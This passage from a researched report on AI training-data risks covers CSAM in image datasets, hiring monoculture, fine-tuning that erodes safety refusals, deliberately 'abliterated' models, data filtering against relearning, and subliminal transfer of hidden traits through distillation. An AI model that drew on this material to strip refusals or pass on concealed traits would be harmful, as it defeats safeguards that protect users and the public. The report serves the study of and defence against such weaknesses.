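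Amazon's confirmed cases also show that a large developer was still collecting CSAM from the public web two years after Thiel's report. Amazon hasn't said how much data it scanned, so outsiders can't tell whether 4,376 cases represent a high or low rate.

### What hash matching and adult-content filters miss

A dataset that passes a hash-matching scan today may fail next year because investigators have added more images to the database. Developers therefore also need classifiers, and the most readily available kind is a filter for adult sexual content.

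Such filters are a poor substitute. They miss exploitative images without nudity, the weakness Thorn saw in Mistral's filtering, and they don't judge the age of the person in the image, which helps determine whether it is illegal. LAION had combined automatic ratings with keywords such as "underaged". Thiel thought this was unlikely to work because people who post abuse images don't label them that way and because "underaged" is a legal concept that image models capture poorly. LAION now says that even the best current filters aren't reliable enough without lists of known images.

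The filters can themselves be trained on contaminated data. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers have used to build nudity detectors. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 images in it that were known or suspected abuse material or other harmful images of minors (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). More than 250 academic works had cited or used the collection or a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these works, 29 relied on the classifier and 13 used the images themselves. Many of these researchers presumably did not know that the collection contained such material.

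A classifier designed for CSAM should do better, but until recently outsiders had almost no way to check. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released one, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and published test results. NCMEC had given the company controlled access to images from past cases to train and evaluate the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups.

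A developer that cleaned its data with this tool alone could miss more than a third of the abuse images of Black children, compared with at most about 16% of those of other children. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other suppliers of such classifiers have published no comparable results, so their tools could be worse.

### Harm to the children in the images

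People can object to training on CSAM without believing that it changes a model's output. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, treat the presence of abuse images in training data as a harm to the victims in itself. The IEEE Spectrum article goes further and argues that every use of a model trained on these images revictimises the children, even if the user asks for a picture of a landscape.

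Survivors have described the distress of knowing that strangers look at their images, but nobody looks at an image during training, and one picture among billions may leave no recoverable trace. This seems a good reply to the claim about landscapes, but it is less convincing as a defence of the training itself, because the developer has still copied a record of a child's abuse and used it to make a product. The child never agreed to this and would almost certainly have refused.

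Thiel found identical copies of some images in the dataset and warned that this repetition reinforces the images of particular victims. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce the likeness of a survivor whose pictures have circulated widely. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens.

Removing CSAM from training data is worthwhile for the sake of the people depicted in the material, whatever effect it has on a model's abilities. It also keeps the developer from holding illegal files.

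### Whether the images teach a model to make more

Before Thiel's study, researchers who worked on child abuse thought that models produced abuse imagery only by combining concepts learned from adult pornography with concepts learned from ordinary photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). This ability to combine separately learned concepts, called compositional generalisation, is what makes image generators useful. For example, a model trained on many images of giraffes and of space suits can draw a giraffe in a space suit, even if no training image showed one.

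The discovery of CSAM in LAION-5B showed that some models had trained on actual examples. Thiel's report says that this material probably has some influence, but that its presence doesn't prove a large effect beyond the model's ability to combine concepts. Many people drew a stronger conclusion, that the material was why the models could produce abuse images, and the IEEE Spectrum article says so directly.

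It is unclear how much the illegal images in training data contribute to a model's ability to generate child sexual abuse material. A few thousand images are a tiny part of a dataset of billions, and compositional generalisation could explain the ability without them. But duplicated images have a disproportionate influence, and later fine-tuning can build on weak associations. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the illegal images and one without, and compare what they produce, but both the training and the comparison would be crimes in most places.

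Models may be able to generate abuse images through compositional generalisation, which means combining concepts they learned separately. If so, a developer could remove every abuse image from its training data and still release a dangerous model. The 2024 guidelines therefore also ask developers to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data.

### Filtering out a whole concept

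A developer could try to prevent dangerous combinations by removing one of the concepts altogether. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this by removing images of children from training data. They explain why the alternatives are unattractive:

| What the developer removes | What happens | Drawback |
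|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | The model can't learn from those images | It may still combine other concepts |
| Adult sexual content | Models trained this way have still produced explicit images | The category is hard to define, so filters miss some of it |
| All children | The model has more difficulty depicting them | Filters miss some, and related concepts suffer |
| All people | Researchers couldn't get an earlier model to depict anyone | The model is useless for most purposes |

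The team first tested how well software can find children in ordinary images, trying more than 20 methods on two collections of captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the images with children. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Because they couldn't lawfully test for CSAM, they tested for images of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute that also requires a model to combine two concepts. Human raters judged whether each output showed a child wearing glasses.

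To define success, the team borrowed an idea from cryptography, where a lock is good enough if breaking it would take too long. A model counts as secure against a particular attacker if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*_max,

where *t*₁ is the time the attacker needs to alter the model, *t*₂ is the time to generate and check one image, and *Q* is the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success. The developer chooses *t*_max, which might be 20 years. Users of a closed model usually can't change its weights, so the defence has to make *Q* enormous. For an open-weight model, altering the weights has to be about as hard as training a new model from nothing.

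Filtering fell far short of this. The filtered models needed more attempts than the unfiltered ones, but never more than 12. The people they depicted looked at least six years older on average, so the filter had some effect. Fine-tuning then removed most of the protection.

To test whether a perfect filter would work better, the researchers simulated one using a Pokémon character that didn't exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw the character through prompts alone, but after they fine-tuned it, 87 out of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

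Filtering also made the model worse at innocent uses. On one of the two datasets, it became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures included children. Images of mothers showed older women. A more selective filter fixed some of these problems but caused others.

This is the most direct test so far, but images of children wearing glasses are much more common than images combining children with sexual content, and a filter that fails on a common combination might work better on a rarer one. The models were also small and based on an old design. The researchers tested filtering alone, but a company that runs a closed model can also scan prompts and outputs and ban users who keep trying to generate abuse material. The result is more worrying for open-weight models because their developers can't rely on those other defences.

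Ó Ciardha and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about filtering. They cite 2025 research by O'Brien and colleagues in which careful selection of training data made models more resistant to tampering, but they accept that determined fine-tuning can still undo that resistance.

### How the law gets in the way of testing

The laws that forbid CSAM have few exceptions for people trying to prevent it. Thiel said that rumours about LAION-5B had circulated for some time before his study, but that researchers weren't allowed to search for abuse images and would have had to report any they found. His own study was possible because, unlike most research groups, he could send links to a service permitted to check them and pass the matches to a charity permitted to view the images.

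Testing models is even harder, because fingerprints and links don't help and testing directly would be illegal where Creţu and colleagues work. They therefore can't confirm that their results for children wearing glasses apply to abuse images. A developer that uses a similar substitute to show that its model is safe has the same problem. Some governments have begun to create exceptions for authorised testers.

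## When many applications share one model and fail the same people

The recruitment company can't learn from testing its own tool whether its competitors' tools reject the same people, because that depends on how alike the tools are.

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of the same group of equally qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the applicants, or 0.8%. If they use the same model and cut-off, all three reject the same 20%, which is 25 times as many.

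| Result for 1,000 applicants | Independent errors | One identical model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all three employers | 8 | 200 |
| Accepted by one or two | 480 | 0 |
| Accepted by all three | 512 | 800 |
| Total acceptances | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Each employer accepts 800 people in both cases, so its own records look the same. The shared model makes no more mistakes in total, but they all fall on the same 200 people. Those people lose more than the others gain, because a first acceptance is worth much more to an applicant than a third.

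Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenisation and proposed a measure of it:

*H* = P(a person fails with all *k* systems) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

*fᵢ* is the failure rate of system *i*, so the denominator is the rate at which people would fail everywhere if the systems erred independently. An *H* of 1 means the errors look independent. In the example, *H* is 25. Dividing by the expected rate accounts for the fact that systems that fail often will fail some people everywhere by chance. But the ratio can mislead. If three identical systems each failed 1% of people, *H* would be 10,000, although they would shut out far fewer people than the employers in the example. It therefore makes sense to look at the ratio and the observed rate together.

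### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that this locks out some applicants, but Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that employers can lose too, even if the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

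In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate, and every candidate accepts.

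If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking of equal accuracy, it would get that ranking's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Its average gain from independence is

E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the top two candidates on its own list and σ₁ is the value of the other firm's hire. The last term equals 1 if the two lists have different people at the top and 0 otherwise. Under several common models of ranking error the gain is positive. When two lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is still better, on average, than the second.

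A rational firm will give up this independence if the algorithm is accurate enough. But a firm that hires more accurately also tends to take a better candidate from its rival, and it has no reason to care about its rival's loss. Over some range of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used it.

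"Welfare" in this argument means the total value of the people hired, so it leaves out applicants' interests. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are also small. In one with three candidates, welfare falls by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under some others it can help.

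A different Kleinberg, with Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best achievable welfare is at most twice what firms get when each chooses in its own interest, for any number of firms and ranking methods. They find this reassuring, though it still allows half the value to be lost. The proof assumes, roughly, that every ranking method is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model that consistently underrates older applicants would violate that assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

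### Early tests of shared data and shared models

Companies rarely use identical systems, so Bommasani and his co-authors asked in 2022 whether sharing components was enough to make systems fail the same people. They trained small models for different tasks on census and loan records, using either the same people's records for every task or different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally increased homogenisation, while accuracy stayed almost the same. In the census data, homogenisation was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where *H* was close to 1, so an audit that compares only racial groups could miss it.

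The results for shared base models were mixed. In a test with celebrity photographs, models built on CLIP were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. The method of adaptation also mattered, as it does for bias transfer. Among the models that shared a base, retraining only a final layer produced more homogeneous results than fine-tuning all the weights, for both images and text.

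In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial services, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on each of eleven datasets, using predictions collected between 2020 and 2022. On all eleven, the services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives four examples, with the expected rates and ratios calculated from the published error rates.

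| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | Expected to fail with all three | Observed | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

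Some recordings and photographs are harder than others, which would make any set of systems fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of the cases were around 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They consider that extreme, but it doesn't seem impossible for noisy recordings or ambiguous faces. They couldn't test whether shared components caused the joint failures, because the companies disclose little about how they built the services.

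Human judgement is not necessarily more varied than that of AI models. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were more likely to succeed or fail together than two AI models were. But the models failed together 8.2% more often than independent errors would predict on the darkest skin and 1.5% less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

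### Language models from different suppliers make similar errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Counting only wrong answers makes sense because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

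Errors were more similar among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The problem may therefore not fade as models improve. Part of the agreement may be harmless, however. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and accurate models may agree because they make only the plausible errors.

The team then had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but the employers' rejections were still far from independent. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable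 for the job, and a good screening system should reject them everywhere.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested open-weight models from ten suppliers, before and after post-training. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

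| Candidates excluded | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the increase seems to have a benign cause. Post-training made the models give more weight to how well a candidate's skills, degree and previous jobs matched the vacancy, so they agreed more about who was better. A choice between two people always means rejecting one, and if one is clearly weaker, all ten models should reject that person.

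The age gap is harder to excuse because the older and younger candidates had the same qualifications. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates. Intermediate versions of one supplier's model suggest that this shift came from fine-tuning on example answers, a stage for which developers often use the same public datasets. The models showed no consistent shift for race or gender.

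### What records of real applicants show

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and a model trained for each position then recommends them or doesn't. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so if someone plays badly once, the same result may be used in applications to several employers.

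Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, a model rejected 41.8% of applicants. If that rate applied independently to every position, the figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, is also well below what they observed.

For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers, and found that its rejections looked independent. They take this as a sign that centralised screening causes the excess. But the earlier researchers had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would do badly everywhere even if every employer used a different vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge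 that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

Their simulation suggests that few people would be rejected by every model. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least successful was recommended by 52, though nobody applies for 495 jobs. When applicants looked more widely than they had in reality, but only among related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

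These are real outcomes, but the tools scored applicants on games, and the data end in 2022, before most employers had tried a language model. The experiments by Kim and Bone used language models, but without the prompts, cut-off scores and human review that real employers add. None of these studies follows the same applicants through several employers' language-model tools. So it is reasonable to expect correlated rejections from the recruitment company's product and its competitors', but nobody yet knows how many there are.

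### Does it matter if the number of jobs is fixed?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. An employer that can't hire its first choice moves down its list until it has filled the job. If the three employers in the example have 600 jobs between them, 400 of the 1,000 applicants will go without one, whether or not the employers share a model.

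This is a good objection to counting rejections as lost jobs. Kim and colleagues also found that, with the number of jobs fixed, hired applicants did better under a single shared model because several employers wanted them and they could choose the one they preferred. Sending 30 applications rather than one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, but raised it sevenfold when employers ranked people at random, so the shared model gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.

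However, it still matters who the 400 are, and whether they are the same people next year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its ranking as people gain experience and qualifications. That is true of skills, but people can't become younger, and Bone and colleagues found that the most consistent bias was by age.

The objection also depends on places being scarce. If every speech recogniser misunderstands a person's accent, nobody else gains a place. For the many uses of generative models that are like this, the simple count of people whom every system fails is close to the right measure of harm.

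### Correcting a shared model, or switching to another

A shared model does have the advantage of being easier to correct. If twenty employers use it through an interface, the supplier can fix a flaw for all of them at once, whereas separate tools would each need fixing. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when the outcomes all follow from one ranking.

A supplier that checks only its overall figures can miss disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

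Ordinary updates don't seem to solve the problem either. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial services they studied improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. One update to Amazon's service fixed 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones. Nobody had designed these updates to reduce shared failures, so a deliberate effort might do better. However, a company that downloaded the weights won't get any corrections if it never updates them.

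Employers could instead choose different suppliers. This helped in Kim's simulation, but many people still got no interview. Hedden and Raghavan attribute similar errors partly to overlapping training data. That is plausible because many developers draw on the same web archives, but Kim's team didn't measure the overlap, and the controlled experiments from 2022 used much smaller models. Averaging the scores of several models may produce better hires, as it did in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, which assumed independent errors. But if every employer used the same average, they would all still reject the same people.

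Companies may also offer the same model under different brand names. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

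## What survives fine-tuning and distillation, and what is lost

Suppose the recruitment company downloads a model whose developer trained it to refuse requests for help with fraud, then fine-tunes it on old CVs and interview notes that never mention fraud. The company can't assume the refusals will still work, because safety training is often less durable than stereotypes and memorised text, which can survive this kind of fine-tuning.

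### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A developer has two main ways to stop a model from giving out dangerous information. It can train the model on everything and then teach it to refuse certain requests, or it can remove the dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Either model may give nothing useful when asked a dangerous question, but only the first has the answer in its weights and can reveal it if later training weakens its refusals.

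*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, cites the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities that the model still has. Consistent with this view, memorised novels resurfaced when researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing a capability is extremely hard once a base model has it.

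### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The best-known evidence on refusals is now old and comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots of the time on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade.

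| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat with an image encoder | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca fine-tuning data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

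In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Canada's National Research Council with newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They again fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, without any safety-related examples, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Both models fulfilled substantially more after fine-tuning on either dataset.

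The team also repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. A company that tested two models once each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference in safety. Even a single copy gave inconsistent answers when asked twice to insult Asian students, criticising the user the first time and writing something racist the second.

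The score also measures whether a model complies with a request, not how harmful its answer is. When the team asked the Llama model for insults to use on a relative at dinner, it wrote a harmless sentence about the economy, which the automatic grader counted as compliance.

To find out what weakened the refusals, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less harm than fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers. The new content therefore seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself. This is a problem for companies, which usually fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

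The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the plain pretrained versions, so it is unclear which the team started from. If the team used the pretrained versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the increase may come from their learning to answer questions at all.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's interface, and it then fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. They infer from a safety evaluation mentioned in the job's log that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. A supplier that does the fine-tuning on its own servers can check the result and repair it, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know when someone has fine-tuned it.

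### Models that someone else has already fine-tuned

Many companies download models that strangers have adapted. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) scored such models from Hugging Face on 15 public benchmarks covering safety, cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. It compared each model with the instruction-tuned model from the same family.

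They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, filtered these by keyword, and had a language model check how well each model card described the task, method, data and safety. From the best-documented ones they picked a varied, non-random set by hand, including some that people had made unsafe on purpose. The main comparison covers derivatives from two families, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and the table gives six of them. Differences are in percentage points, and a minus sign means a worse score than the original model's.

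| Derivative | Safety | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Llama: Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen: hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family, but that average includes the original pretrained model, which never had safety training. The average loss for the other seven models is about 3.1 points. The four Qwen derivatives showed no average loss of safety, but they were on average 20 points worse at answering harmless requests. As the last row shows, the two scores need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless.

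These results are milder and more mixed than those from the laboratory, and with only eleven models they are hard to generalise from. Well-documented models may come from more careful people than the average upload does, which would make the sample safer than is typical, but the deliberately unsafe models make it less safe.

A model's label was a poor guide to its safety. A model labelled "abliterated", the usual term for one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, lost less than two points, while a coding assistant lost more than 13. Either the purpose of fine-tuning predicts little about its side effects, or the benchmarks miss much of what changed in the abliterated model. Either way, the recruitment company would have to test a downloaded model itself, several times, and again after its own fine-tuning.

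### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the alternative, which is to remove a subject from the data before pretraining. The study, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether an open-weight model would then stay ignorant of that subject, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons. Because the dangerous information itself is too risky to work with, the researchers substituted published and fairly harmless facts that experts had selected as closely related to it.

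They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One saw all the data. For the others, software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised words. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 4.96% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

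The standard test of this knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. This competing safeguard is extra training that disrupts a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

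Filtering did not appear to reduce performance outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested 53 other academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, common sense and reading comprehension, but they acknowledge that removing so many documents could have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents can throw away a lot of good material.

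### How long the ignorance lasts

The advantage of filtering became clear when the researchers trained the models further. They first used ordinary Wikipedia text to represent a customer's innocent fine-tuning. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the forbidden subject. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a supplier with well-meaning customers.

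The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the relevant biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 training steps isn't very much, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, and note that the benchmark and datasets in this field cost more than $200,000 to make. Their expectation is plausible, but they accept that nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

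In a later study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also found that filtering made knowledge harder to restore than unlearning after pretraining did, this time with medical knowledge. They then interrupted pretraining on the filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the material the model was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

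All these models are small by current standards, and O'Brien's had no instruction tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that this kind of protection requires large datasets, a lot of computing power and access to the training process. Only a developer has all three, so the recruitment company can't add this protection later.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on a scientific paper's abstract, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented them from using it this way, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than either alone. But no combination withstood both further training and supplied information.

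This matters for any product that searches the web or reads documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the page without the model's help. That is a fair reply when the danger lies in a simple fact, but less so when the page is hard to understand.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving. O'Brien's team suggests that developers can filter out precise facts because they come from few documents, whereas a model can be rude or follow a harmful request without any particular piece of knowledge. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

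If this explanation is right, filtering should work well against a stranger's phone number but badly against the association of engineering with men, which is spread over millions of documents. It may also help explain why removing pictures of children from training data gave little protection to open-weight image models. Children are common in photographs, and a model that has learned roughly what people look like has much less left to learn about children than a model trained without a specialised part of biology has to learn about that subject.

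### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Distillation raises a different problem, because the student can pick up a trait that nobody can see in the teacher's outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that first showed this. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it only to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

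They also gave a mathematical reason to expect it when teacher and student start from the same weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, explain. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ to the shared weights. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is a matrix showing how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*δ. Multiplying this by δ shows whether the two changes point the same way:

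δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = ‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the training data are about. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different. It is also only a partial explanation, since the teacher in the cat experiment got its trait from an instruction, not from a change to its weights.

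Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be very simple, even though a person reading the lists of numbers would find nothing objectionable. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models, and between 5% and 36% in another.

### Does the student need the same base model?

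Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred little or not at all between different base models. Several teams have since tested this finding, and it holds up as a rule of thumb. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and compared them with control students whose teachers lacked the trait. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control did, and how much that preference typically rose in those runs.

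| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes in one family | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

These rows cover Pythia models, and the last row also includes the OLMo family. The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it is usually slight without one. However, the largest increase between models with different weights and data order was 61 points.

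Experiments with larger models give similar results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same lists did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. The trait can also be a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, although it remained far behind the teacher. A student with a different base model did not measurably improve.

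Ordinary prose may be less safe than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text, possibly because prose can contain hints that a filter misses.

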